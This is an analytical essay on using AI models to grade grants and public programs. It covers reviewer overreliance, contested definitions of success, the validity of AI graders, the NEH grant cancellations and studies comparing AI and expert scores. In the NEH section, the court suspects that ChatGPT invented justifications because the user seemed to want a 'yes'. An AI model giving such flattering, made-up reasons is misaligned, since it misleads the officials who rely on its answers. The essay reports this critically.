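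Ligthart, Lampers and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI and Data Analysis in a Performance Audit to Determine Overlap*, explain that the Netherlands Court of Audit relied heavily on AI to analyse the data and map where grants and legal duties overlapped. The Court's auditors set the question and were responsible for the conclusion. The Court's *Energy-saving obligation in combination with financial incentives* (2026) covers 17 schemes between 2019 and 2024 and finds that ministers had fully or partly prevented the overlap in 11 of them. Its *Very limited overlap between energy saving obligation and financial incentives* (2026) concludes that the combination works well in the great majority of cases, though businesses sometimes get grants for measures they already had to take. A model can match a subsidised heat pump to a line in the regulations, but the Court itself judged whether the remaining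 overlap was acceptable for the sake of a simple scheme.

*From Algorithms to Evidence*, a 2026 book edited by Kerry Bruce, Valentine Joseph Gandhi and Steffen Bohni Nielsen, collects about 30 more cases. In a review of the book, Weitzenegger (2026) highlights Hailemichael Taye Beyene's evaluation of progress against poverty in sub-Saharan Africa. Beyene compared cases to find which combinations of conditions go with success. If each condition is either present or absent, adding one doubles the number of possible combinations, so 22 conditions allow about 4.2 million and 10 allow 1,024. ChatGPT helped Beyene reduce the 22 conditions to 10 by proposing how to group and name them and simulating how they might cause the outcome.

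Beyene made every decision about which conditions to keep. This mattered because an analysis can't show that a condition is important if someone has already thrown it out. Beyene rejected some of the model's suggestions because they overlapped, and others because they missed informal political arrangements or the bargaining between governments and donors. A record of what the model suggested, what the evaluator did with it and why lets an outsider check those choices.

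In another chapter, an evaluator named Paschke, working with a grassroots nonprofit, used a custom AI assistant, small AI-written apps for consulting people, and a tool that produced a multimedia explainer. Paschke remained responsible for quality and for putting the results in context. A third evaluator found partway through a project that the client had agreed to AI assistance for only some of the reports, and concluded that evaluators should keep asking for consent as the work changes.

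Montrosse-Moorhead and David, two of the book's contributors, found that evaluators in its cases used AI mostly for description and analysis and almost never for judgement. Weitzenegger treats this as a good rule for practice and advises evaluators not to let AI score, rank or conclude. But the finding only shows how these evaluators chose to work, not whether they were right to keep the judging for themselves. They might have been protecting the most prestigious part of their job. Comparisons of AI and expert scores are better evidence on that question.

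### When the reviewer just agrees

Assisting is hardest to separate from judging when the model proposes a grade. Weitzenegger lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, among the risks that the book's contributors identify. An official with three hundred proposed grades to sign has a reason to agree with them, since disagreeing means reading more and explaining why.

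The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) makes the use of AI in reviewing completion reports a separate objective. The group's reviewers already start from the project team's own rating, but they know the team has an interest in a good one. They could find a model's grade harder to reject because the model has no obvious interest in the result.

The tests that IEG describes measure what the model produces. They don't measure how well an evaluator does after seeing it, which also depends on how many errors the evaluator catches and how many correct grades the evaluator spoils. Suppose the model gets a share $e$ of grades wrong. The reviewer corrects a share $c$ of those errors, but also changes a share $o$ of the correct grades to wrong ones. Then

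$$\text{final error rate} = e(1-c) + (1-e)\,o$$

With invented figures for a model that gets 10% of 300 grades wrong, the results vary a lot:

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct grades spoiled | Wrong grades at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 30 |
| Careful | 60% | 2% | about 17 |
| Hurried | 10% | 1% | about 30 |
| Overconfident | 60% | 10% | 39 |

A hurried reviewer adds little to the AI's assessment beyond approving it. An overconfident reviewer catches as many of the AI's errors as a careful one, but does more harm than good by also rejecting assessments that were correct. A funder therefore can't fix overreliance on AI simply by telling reviewers to disagree more often.

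The reviewer improves on the model only if $c/o$ is greater than $(1-e)/e$. For the model in the table, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong grade as a correct one. If the model got only 2% of grades wrong, the reviewer would have to be more than 49 times as likely. The reviewer would also see only one error in every fifty reports, and would be likely to stop looking for them. Supporters of AI grading can fairly argue that, once the model is accurate enough, a routine human check would make grades worse.

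A reviewer who accepts 97% of the model's proposed grades may be careless, or may be carefully checking a very good model, so a funder can't judge reviewers only by how often they change a grade. The funder can test them by replacing the model's grade with a clearly wrong one in a few randomly chosen cases, counting how many they catch, and correcting the rest before any grade takes effect. The reviewers should know that the funder does this, but not in which cases.

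A funder could also run an experiment that randomly assigns which reviewers see the model's grade. Suppose reviewers match the model's grade 60% of the time when they can't see it and 85% of the time when they can. The extra 25 percentage points are the model's influence. To learn whether that influence helps, the funder needs a panel to grade a sample of the same reports without seeing the model's or the reviewers' grades. The reviewers are learning from the model if the extra agreement is mostly on reports where the panel's grade also matches the model's, but they are copying it if the extra agreement extends to reports where the panel's grade differs.

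### Grading first and looking afterwards

The most direct remedy is to have the evaluator record a grade and the reasons for it before seeing the model's grade. The evaluator may then change the grade, but both versions stay on file. This gives the funder a human opinion that the model's grade hasn't influenced, and a third person can review the grants on which the two disagree. Suppose the evaluator is wrong about whether 15% of grants met their goals, the model is wrong about 10%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 22% of grants and both be wrong on only 1.5%, or four or five grants out of 300.

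Those numbers are too optimistic for grading from reports, because the evaluator's and the model's errors will be related. If the grantee invented the 66%, both may base their grades on it. The remedy also loses much of its value if the evaluator starts from the model's summary, since an omission could then mislead both in the same way. A funder should at least have evaluators read the original report and its annexes in full for a random sample of grants, to see whether their grades differ from those based on summaries.

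Another option is to hide the model's grade and show only the evidence. For the job-training grant, the model could list the passages that support the 66% figure, the passages that cast doubt on it, and the questions the report leaves unanswered. This takes less time than a full independent reading and gives the evaluator no grade to copy. But a list with nine supporting passages and one doubtful one still pushes the reader towards a verdict, so someone has to test whether the model finds evidence against the figure as reliably as evidence for it.

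Written reasons also help, provided that evaluators have to give them even when they agree with the AI. If only disagreement needs an explanation, agreeing is the quickest way to finish the work. Beyene's kind of record avoids this because it covers both accepted and rejected suggestions. Someone still has to read and understand the record. IEG's leaders acknowledge that the people who build and use its AI tools know much more about them than the managers who check the work. IEG's strategy therefore gives a group of analysts, data scientists and evaluators a role in overseeing AI, alongside a review board.

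Nearly all of these remedies take some of the time the model was supposed to save. Grading first takes the most, because a person must fully judge every grant before anyone sees the model's grade. A funder that doesn't have time to do this for 300 grants could do it for the 30 where a wrong grade would do the most harm. For the other 270, the funder should assume that the model is in effect deciding the grade, and test it accordingly.

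## The case against AI grading

Testing an AI grader means comparing its grades with correct ones, but critics doubt that every program has a correct grade, because the people who paid for a program, ran it and took part in it may disagree about what it was for. Some add that hardly anyone has done the testing properly. Others would object even to an accurate AI grader, because they think a grade that costs someone money should come from an official who can explain it.

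### Who decides what counts as success

Suppose 330 of the 500 people in the job-training grant did some paid work in the week of the count, but 40 of them worked fewer than ten hours. If any paid work counts, 66% were in work and the grant met its goal. If a job has to be at least ten hours a week, only 290, or 58%, were in work and the grant missed its goal. The grant agreement doesn't define "in work". A ministry that wants people to get back into the habit of work might accept the first reading, while a participant with rent to pay might insist on the second. A model that has to return a single grade will pick one reading, and people who see only the grade won't know there was a choice.

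*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls this problem ambiguity collapse. It happens when a term has several legitimate meanings and a model settles on one, skipping the process by which people would normally argue over the meaning and justify their choice. The paper includes vague terms, which have one meaning but no clear boundary. A more detailed rubric reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For example, a funder could define success as working at least ten hours a week, rather than as higher pay, and still have to decide how to count someone whose hours change every week.

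Gur-Arieh and colleagues think it's worse when a model chooses between meanings than when a person does, partly because one model can apply the same reading to an enormous number of cases. They also suspect that people are more likely to argue with another person's opinion than with a model's polished answer. When a court or government agency settles what a term means, there is usually a known procedure and a named author, so others can challenge the result.

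An Iowa school district had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" under a 2023 state law, and it asked ChatGPT about its books instead of reviewing each one by hand. The Bible is a borderline case under such a law, but a yes or no answer hides that. A grade of "substantial" can similarly hide that a program was almost "modest", or that it was excellent by one standard and poor by another.

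Running the grader twenty times, or asking several different models, doesn't solve this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which several models applied a rule about what would benefit humanity and reached different verdicts in 85% of the scenarios. They would have been more worried if the models had all agreed, because agreement would have made a contested choice look like a fact.

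*The Legitimacy Engine*, an essay about funding for blockchain projects, argues more broadly that every funding algorithm involves a value judgement, because choosing what to measure means choosing what matters. For instance, Optimism used transaction fees as its main measure of impact in one funding round, which favours software that generates a lot of transactions. The essay also criticises Deep Funding's originality score for valuing novelty over maintenance. That seems a bit unfair, since the score doesn't measure how new the work is, but rewarding what it does measure is still a value judgement.

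The best reply is that any grade settles the dispute, whether a person or an AI gives it. The World Bank's rule that a project with modest efficacy can't get a satisfactory rating is also a value judgement, and human reviewers apply it hundreds of times a year. The essay opens with a field officer in Kenya who was asked to list the neediest people in a village for a cash program and put close relatives first. Removing the model would leave the value judgement in place and perhaps make it harder to see.

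The essay's solution is to have people decide what should count and let AI measure it. For the most contentious questions, the essay suggests a paid panel of 30 to 50 people chosen by lot. For the job-training grant, the funder and the grantee could write a ten-hour rule into the agreement.

A model can also help find disagreements nobody anticipated. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a way to moderate online content in which a model judges each case under several rewordings of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes to the people who write the policy. A funder could have a model judge a grant under several definitions of employment, and report, for example, that the grant met its goal if any paid work counts but missed it if a job must be at least ten hours a week. This would tell readers more than a single grade from a human evaluator.

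Some goals are vague on purpose. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite earlier research on how machine learning forces policymakers to spell out their objectives, which can remove the flexibility that let them agree. Some legislators might support job training because they want to spend less on benefits, and others because they want people to earn more. Both groups can vote for a program to "improve employment". But if payment depends on the result, somebody eventually has to choose a definition. The argument is strong against using a model to give one overall score for a loosely worded goal, but much weaker against using one to answer a narrow question people have already agreed on.

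### Adoption before proof

*Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers and companies adopted AI graders before establishing that the grades measure what they are supposed to. The paper mainly concerns models that grade computer-generated text, but its argument draws on measurement theory from the social sciences, which applies just as well to public programs.

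In this theory, a researcher starts with a broad idea, such as "the program worked", and narrows it to a definition, such as "60% of participants were in work after six months". They then choose a procedure for scoring cases against the definition, which produces the scores. A mistake at any stage can make the scores invalid, even if they are consistent.

Researchers usually defend an AI grader by showing that its scores correlate with people's scores. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that this is good evidence only if the human scores are valid. They also show that researchers make this comparison loosely. In SummEval, a widely used set of graded summaries, people rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries at once. Researchers later used these ratings to check AI graders, but one team gave its model a three-point scale, another also tried a scale of 1 to 100, and a third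 didn't define fluency at all. The people and the models were given somewhat different instructions, so it's hard to know what matching scores would prove.

A little mathematics shows how much room this leaves for error. Let $r_{MH}$ be the correlation between the model's grades and the human grades, and $r_{HT}$ the correlation between the human grades and the true results. The correlation between the model's grades and the true results, $r_{MT}$, can then be anywhere in the range

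$$r_{MH}\,r_{HT} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{MH}^2)(1-r_{HT}^2)}$$

Suppose the model's grades have a correlation of 0.8 with the human graders' grades, which in turn have a correlation of 0.6 with the truth. The model's correlation with the truth could then be anything from 0 to 0.96. It would be 0 if the model had learned only the part of the human grades unrelated to results, such as a preference for confident reports, and 0.96 if it had reproduced few of the human graders' mistakes. Both extremes are unlikely, but the model's agreement with the human graders doesn't rule out either.

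Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that models replace the criteria in their instructions with their own interpretations and mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance. An AI grading public programs could similarly confuse criteria by giving a project a better efficacy rating because its objectives fit the country's strategy, which belongs under relevance.

Deep Funding shows how hard it can be to get enough data for a proper test. According to *The Legitimacy Engine*, the project had collected only about 600 judgements after a year, and 64.5% of the comparisons came from a single juror, with nobody to confirm or contradict them. The essay estimates a margin of error of about 11% either way and concludes that picking a winning model from such data is statistically meaningless. That conclusion goes too far, because noisy data can still expose a terrible model, though it may well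 be unable to distinguish the best model from the fifth best.

Supporters of AI grading can reply that human graders haven't passed these tests either. The World Bank's evaluators describe their own ratings as proxies, and nobody suggests that they stop work until someone has proved the ratings valid. Models have also improved a great deal since the studies that Chehbouni and colleagues rely on. Many of those studies are about the quality of writing, where there may be no fact that settles who is right. For the job-training grant, payroll records could show how many people had jobs, so a funder could check both human and AI grades against such records for a sample of grants.

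I think the argument's main weakness as a case for a ban is that it supports testing AI graders first, not rejecting them permanently.

A funder that dismisses its human graders before testing an AI grader loses the people whose grades it would need for comparison. Grantees will also start writing for the AI grader, so later reports may not resemble the ones it would have graded well.

### The humanities grants case

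In early April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds work in fields such as history and literature. Officials used ChatGPT to help choose which grants to cancel. ChatGPT sorted the grants by topic and didn't grade their results, and some of the projects hadn't started. But the case shows what can happen when officials act on a model's one-line verdicts, and a federal court has examined it in detail.

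*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes how the officials made their choices. President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects. NEH staff rated how closely each grant awarded since January 2021 was related to these subjects. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit created to cut spending, then took over. Neither had any previous experience in government or in managing grants.

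Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had marked as unrelated to DEI. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no and include an explanation in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh never read the grant applications.

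ChatGPT returned "yes" for a project to preserve recordings of Boston Pops concerts, with the explanation that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. It also returned "yes" for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city governments and a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust.

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings and sent the lists to NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, who didn't know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. McDonald asked DOGE to spare the grants whose explanations showed no connection to DEI, but acknowledged in the same email that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE then sent the cancellation letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. McMahon counts 1,057 that lost their funding solely because the process had linked them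 to DEI.

Scholarly associations, an authors' group and several grantees sued. The government argued that it was lawfully carrying out the president's policies and reducing spending. On 7 May 2026, McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled against it on three grounds:

- The cancellations violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because the government took money away from private speakers over views it associated with them, or over their link to the previous administration.
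- They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because officials used characteristics such as race, religion and sex to select grants.
- DOGE had no legal authority to end NEH grants.

The government had also argued that if anything had discriminated between viewpoints, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government couldn't name a case in which Fox had read ChatGPT's explanation, disagreed with it and kept the grant. McMahon also suspected that ChatGPT had made up reasons because the user seemed to want them. That was a guess based on how poor the reasons were, but the question's wording, "relate at all", did make it easy to answer yes.

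McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations and told it to withdraw the letters, but didn't order it to pay the grants immediately. *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) reported the next day that it wasn't clear whether the government planned to appeal. NEH has begun to restore the grants, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Middle Tennessee State University's reference article on the case.

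### What would carry over to an AI grade

The findings on free speech and equal protection would rarely apply to a grade based on results. A funder that fails the job-training grant because 58% of participants found work instead of 60% isn't punishing anyone's opinions. McMahon also didn't rule that agencies can't use AI. The claim that would matter most for a careless AI grade is that the cancellations were "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that the government hadn't properly considered or explained them, and McMahon left that claim open.

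The same reasoning about responsibility would apply to AI grading. An agency that chooses the model, writes the rubric and adopts the grade can't blame the model if the grade is unlawful.

The reasoning about authority might carry over too, because McMahon considered who had made the decisions, not just who had signed them. McDonald later claimed to have made the final decisions, but couldn't explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others. An official who signs three hundred AI grades without being able to explain them could face similar questions. The comparison isn't exact, since DOGE was an outside body with no power over the grants, while an agency's own software would belong to the agency with that power.

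The case also shows why records matter. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which revealed that anyone had used AI. It produced about 3,700 more after the court ordered it to complete the record. McMahon had held that a court needs to see the material and reasoning that officials relied on at the time, and can't accept reasons they come up with later. For an AI grade, this would mean keeping the model version, its instructions, the documents it read and the result of every run.

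McMahon explains that the law governing NEH covers the grading of grants. Recipients must submit financial and project reports. If the chairperson finds that a recipient has substantially failed to satisfy the grant's purposes, the chairperson may consider that failure in future funding decisions, stop the recipient from using NEH's name in connection with the project, or require a disclaimer in anything the recipient publishes from it. A model could help the chairperson judge whether a recipient has failed, but the law gives the decision to the chairperson. For grants to state humanities councils, the chairperson must also give reasonable notice and an opportunity for a hearing before halting payments over serious violations.

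A more general federal regulation lets an agency end a grant if the recipient breaks its terms or, where the law allows, if the grant no longer serves the program's goals or the agency's priorities. The agency must state the termination rules in the award, and recipients can object to certain decisions. These rules cover who decides and on what grounds, so they would still apply if an agency used software.

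Rules that let grantees object to a termination do more for a grantee whose funding is cut off halfway than for one that gets a bad grade at the end. By then the grantee has usually received the money, so there may be no termination to object to. The grade may instead hurt the grantee a year later, when a new application fails.

### Reasons and appeals

Supporters of AI grading can fairly say that people did most of the harm in the NEH case. Before using ChatGPT, Fox searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality". He and Cavanaugh also overruled the one senior official who objected. A well-written rubric and an official with the power to reject the model's answers would have prevented many of the sillier results.

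An AI grade can be easier to challenge than a person's. If the funder publishes its setup, a grantee can run the same model on the same documents, change one disputed fact and see whether the grade changes. A grantee can't run that test on a human evaluator, whose explanation may partly be an attempt to justify a first impression.

This reply is good but limited, because rerunning the model shows what would change the grade, not whether the grade was justified. Somebody still has to compare the evidence with the rubric and take responsibility for the conclusion. *The Legitimacy Engine* borrows the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's phrase "the problem of many hands" for what happens otherwise: the developer blames the training data, the data labellers blame their guidelines, and the user blames the model. Naming a responsible official helps only if that official has the time and the authority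 to change grades.

It would be cheaper to let the AI grade stand unless the grantee appeals, and have an official decide each appeal from scratch, but grantees only appeal grades that are too low. Suppose a model gets 30 of 300 grades wrong, failing 15 programs that deserved to pass and passing 15 that deserved to fail. If 10 of the wrongly failed grantees appeal and win, 20 wrong grades remain, and 15 of them are undeserved passes. Appeals are worth having because they protect grantees, but they can make the full set of grades more flattering. The five wrongly failed grantees that don't appeal are also likely to be the ones with the least money and staff.

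### The housing department's spending tool

Small grantees are one of the main worries about an AI tool that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has been preparing to review grant spending. FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026) reports that HUD sends out about $77 billion a year, and that its acting chief financial officer, Irving Dennis, told senators the department doesn't know how grantees spend the money. Dennis wants to use AI to collect information on every payment a grantee makes to a supplier, along with the invoice or contract behind it. He called a trial with 10 grantees a "great success" and was aiming to launch the tool on 30 September 2026.

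The tool checks spending, not results. Whether an invoice supports a payment is a much narrower question than whether a housing program succeeded, so the answer is less likely to depend on the model's own definition of success. The tool could also catch fraud that the grantee's own report would leave out.

Housing and technology experts told FedScoop that small grantees may not be able to afford to contest the AI's mistakes. If clearing up a wrongly flagged payment costs $5,000 in staff time and accounting fees, that is 0.1% of a $5 million grant but 10% of a $50,000 one. Many grantees may also have had little time to prepare. FedScoop contacted dozens of housing organisations and think tanks a few weeks or less before the planned launch, and none had heard of the tool.

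The experts also worried that the tool could make it easier to base funding decisions on politics. Officials could search a database of every payment for fraud, but also for suppliers or causes they dislike, much as Fox searched the NEH descriptions. Dennis said the trial had got people in the White House, Congress and the department excited about what they could do with the data. Rules about who may search the database, and for what, would therefore matter at least as much as the model's accuracy.

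The trial provides little evidence of the tool's accuracy. Even if HUD had chosen the 10 grantees at random and the tool had wrongly flagged none of them, it could still wrongly flag about one in four grantees across the whole program.

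## Do AI grades agree with expert grades?

The closest large test of an AI grader on finished work comes from British universities. The UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) periodically assesses their research, and funding bodies use the results to allocate public money. In 2021, a quarter of the marks were for impact case studies, five-page accounts in which a department claims that its research benefited people outside academia. A case study is a lot like a completion report because it describes results rather than plans, and the people who write it want a good grade.

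In *Assessing the societal influence of academic research with ChatGPT*, Kousha and Thelwall (2024) gave ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small, cheap model, 6,220 of these case studies and the REF's guidelines for its own experts. The experts had scored each case from one to four stars for its reach (how many people benefited, and how varied they were) and significance (how much difference the research made to them). The model used the same scale, and the researchers averaged its scores over up to 30 runs.

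Kousha and Thelwall couldn't check the model's scores case by case, because the REF had destroyed the experts' individual scores as a matter of policy. It publishes only the share of each department's case studies at each star level. They therefore compared the model's score for each case with the average for the department that submitted it. The correlation was 0.36 overall and positive in all 34 fields, ranging from 0.18 in economics to 0.56 in psychology. When they averaged the model's scores by department too, the highest correlation was 0.71, in sport science.

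### What the departmental averages hide

A department with an average of three stars may have submitted one case worth four and another worth two, and the published figures can't show whether the model scored the better case higher. Kousha and Thelwall expect the real agreement to be higher than they measured, because a departmental average is an imprecise substitute for a case's own score. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) uses the same substitute for journal articles and also expects the real agreement to be higher, provided there is no bias.

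That condition matters a great deal. Let $s$ be the spread of the departmental averages divided by the spread of the individual scores, so that $s$ is less than 1. If the model responds only to the merits of each case, then

$$\text{measured correlation} = s \times \text{true correlation}$$

But if it responds only to the department, perhaps because it recognises a famous university, then

$$\text{true correlation} = s \times \text{measured correlation}$$

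Nobody can calculate $s$ without the destroyed scores. If $s$ were 0.5, the true correlation behind the measured 0.36 could be 0.72 in the first situation and 0.18 in the second.

### Does the model weigh the evidence?

The model did best when it read only the title and a summary of about 100 words. These are the results with the REF's standard instructions and five runs per case:

| Text the model read | Correlation with departmental average | Model's average score |
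|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.24 | 3.46 |
| Title and summary | 0.34 | 3.85 |
| Title, summary and details of the impact | 0.14 | 3.99 |
| Entire case study | 0.18 | 4.00 |

The summary states what the department claims to have achieved, but most of the evidence comes later. Kousha and Thelwall conclude that the model was making an "intelligent guess" rather than fully assessing each case.

I think some of the drop happened simply because the model gave almost every entire case study the top mark. It gave 99% of them four stars in all five runs, while the experts' average was 3.24. Grades that uniform can barely rank the case studies, whether or not the model understood the evidence. Stricter instructions only raised the correlation for the title and summary from 0.337 to 0.349, a difference that could easily be chance.

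The model's explanations are more worrying. Kousha and Thelwall read a random sample of 100 and found fair criticisms in some, such as a lack of measurable outcomes. But in others the model marked health research down for failing to transform sectors beyond health, and in several it gave three stars without naming a specific fault.

*Scoring structured academic documents with large language models* (Thelwall, Kousha and He, 2026) repeated the test on 6,010 of the same case studies, using five newer open models, which anyone can download and run. The best result, a correlation of 0.37, came from Google's Gemma 3 when it read the summary and the details of the impact together. The extra detail that had ruined the earlier model's ranking therefore didn't ruin Gemma 3's. However, four of the five models also did better than guesswork when they read any single section, including the list of academic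 references. A list of papers can't show that anyone outside academia benefited, so the models must have been using other clues.

*Using Large Language Models for the Assessment of Sustainable Forest Investment Projects*, by Jannibelli, Luo and colleagues, describes a much smaller test on 23 documents about an actual forestry investment project in South America. A prototype built on GPT-4 searched the documents for relevant passages, summarised those passages and graded the project on 12 criteria. The correlation between its grades and an expert's was −0.10. With only 12 grades, that is consistent with anything from moderate agreement to moderate disagreement.

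The prototype's mistakes are more informative than its correlation. It missed audit reports in the file that repeatedly described poor working conditions, and relied on what the project's owners had written. Its search may have failed because the reports were in Spanish and set out as tables. On natural hazards, the prototype gave the top grade of 5, while the expert consulted an outside database, found a high risk of flooding and gave a 3. A current model that can read all 23 documents in full might well find the audit reports, but it would need access to the database to find the flood risk.

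### Stronger models and a cleaner comparison

Departments also submit a statement to the REF about their research environment, which covers strategy, staff, income and facilities. This statement is less like a completion report, because it mostly describes what a department has rather than what it changed for anyone. But the published score is for the department's environment as a whole, so researchers can compare it directly with a model's score for the statement.

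In *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd (2025) compared ChatGPT's grades with expert grades for 1,872 statements. Grades from ChatGPT 4o-mini, the model from the first case-study test, had a rank correlation with the expert grades above 0.6 in 27 of the 34 fields. The researchers then tried GPT-5 on 58 statements from one field, media studies and library science, where its correlation was 0.82, compared with 0.67 for 4o-mini.

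A stronger model didn't improve agreement in every field. In clinical medicine, the small model gave the top mark to 23 of 31 departments, while the experts gave it to only four. GPT-5.1 gave the top mark nearly as often as the small model, and its rank correlation with the expert grades was about the same, at 0.31.

Some of the agreement may also come from AI graders favouring well-funded departments. Earlier research cited by Kousha and colleagues found that bigger departments with more research income per person got higher expert scores in most fields, so a grader could often agree with the experts just by identifying the rich departments. GPT-5 mentioned funding as a weakness in all 29 statements it scored 3.5 or lower. The equivalent for public programs would be favouring large charities with professional-looking accounts.

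*Just Ask the Model* tests GPT-5 Pro on 60 working papers in economics and social science, using the same rubric as the human evaluators. The model's ranking of the papers by overall quality agreed with a human evaluator's at least as well as two human evaluators' rankings agreed with each other. This is a good reason not to treat the early case-study results as a limit on what AI graders can do. But a working paper contains most of what a reader needs to judge it, while a completion report may leave out the facts that matter most.

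### Agreement on grant applications

Applications describe plans, so they provide only indirect evidence about the grading of results. But funders keep each expert's scores, so researchers can measure both how closely a model agrees with an expert and how closely two experts agree with each other.

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) tested six small and medium-sized open models on 2,267 applications to two UK research councils from 2023. Because the applications were confidential, the team ran the models inside a sealed computer system. The best was the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, with its scores averaged over ten runs with varied instructions.

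The model's rank correlation with an individual reviewer averaged 0.19, compared with 0.24 between two reviewers. (Its correlation with the reviewers' average score was 0.26, but that isn't comparable with 0.24, because an average is less noisy than one person's score.) The gap was much wider at the next stage, where a panel scores the shortlisted applications. The model's correlation with an individual panellist was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between two panellists.

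Panellists may agree more because each scores many applications and gets used to the scale. They also see the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so they start from the same opinions. The model had neither that experience nor the reviewers' scores and comments, and it read only two sections of each application.

Low agreement between reviewers also limits how closely anyone can match a single reviewer. Suppose each reviewer's score combines an opinion that reviewers in general share with a personal quirk unrelated to anyone else's. A single reviewer's correlation with the shared opinion is then √0.24, or about 0.49, and the model's correlation with it is 0.19/0.49, or about 0.39. So the model was a somewhat worse judge than a typical reviewer.

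*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) found a larger gap between AI and expert grades. Six open models scored 142 Swedish applications for medical research fellowships from 1994 on the research question, the methods and the applicant's competence. The average correlation with the experts' scores was 0.22. The highest was 0.33, again for Gemma 3 using only the title and summary.

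For 26 applications that two expert panels had scored, the correlation between the panels' scores was 0.62. With so few applications, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. The panels also probably had information about the applicants and their host laboratories that the models lacked. A 1997 study of the same competition found that women had to be far more productive than men to get similar scores, so agreement with these panels isn't entirely a good thing.

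### From correlations to choices

A correlation of 0.19 doesn't mean much to an official choosing between two applications. A more useful figure is how often two graders would put a random pair in the same order. If scores are roughly normal, meaning that they follow a bell curve, this probability is

$$P(\text{same order}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}, \qquad r = 2\sin\left(\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right)$$

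Here $\rho$ is the rank correlation and $r$ is the corresponding Pearson correlation. Two graders would agree on 50% of pairs if their scores were unrelated and on all pairs if their rankings were identical.

| Graders | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| UK applications: model and reviewer | 0.19 | 56% |
| UK applications: two reviewers | 0.24 | 58% |
| UK applications: model and panellist | 0.14 | 55% |
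| UK applications: two panellists | 0.38 | 63% |
| Swedish applications: best model and panels | 0.33 | 61% |
| Swedish applications: two panels | 0.62 | 72% |
| Research environments, one field: GPT-5 and experts | 0.82 | 81% |

Out of 100 random pairs of UK applications, a second reviewer would agree with the first on 58, and the model would agree with the first on 56. If a funder already relies on one hurried reviewer, replacing that reviewer with the model would change little by this measure. But both figures are close to the 50 expected by chance, so a funder could just as reasonably conclude that it shouldn't rely on either the model or a single reviewer.

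### Good rankings can hide bad grades

Rank correlation ignores the level and spread of scores, and the models' scores were higher and more tightly bunched than the reviewers'. In the first of the four UK funding rounds, reviewers gave an average of 4.37 out of 6, with a standard deviation of 0.82, while Gemma 3 gave an average of 4.70, with a standard deviation of 0.29. The other rounds showed the same pattern.

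With a pass mark of 4 in that round, the reviewers would have failed about a third of the applications and the model would have failed fewer than one in a hundred, assuming both sets of scores were roughly normally distributed.

A funder choosing among applications can avoid this problem by ignoring the scores and using only the ranking, which is why Thelwall and colleagues treat the ranking as the useful part of the output. A ranking is much less useful for deciding whether programs met their goals. If the funder always fails the bottom third, it will fail a third of its programs even in a year when all of them met their goals. To set a sensible pass mark, it needs experts to grade a sample of the same reports, and it has to repeat this when the model or the mix of programs changes.

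A model can also be too harsh. In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026) had a language model decide whether 959 Indian research proposals fitted the aims of a funding call. The model rejected 175 of the 323 proposals that the selection committee had chosen, while a search for hand-picked keywords rejected only 68 of them. The model's decisions matched the committee's 72% of the time, but rejecting every proposal would have matched 66% of the time.

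It's hard to know how much of this the model caused, because the researchers don't say which model they used and they added rules that automatically excluded proposals containing certain phrases.

### What averaging can fix

Nearly all of these studies run the model several times and average the scores, which removes some of the random variation between runs. If one run has a correlation of $r_1$ with the experts, and any two runs have a correlation of $c$ with each other, the average of $k$ runs has a correlation of

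$$r_k = r_1\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}}$$

As $k$ grows, this approaches a limit of $r_1/\sqrt{c}$. *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025) reports that averaging five runs of Google's Gemini raised its correlation with expert scores for journal articles by 8%. By the formula, $c$ is then about 0.82, and even unlimited runs would raise the correlation by only about 10% over a single run. For the impact case studies, going from five runs to 30 raised the correlation from 0.349 to 0.356, which also implies a $c$ of about 0.8. A funder would therefore get most of the benefit of averaging from about five runs.

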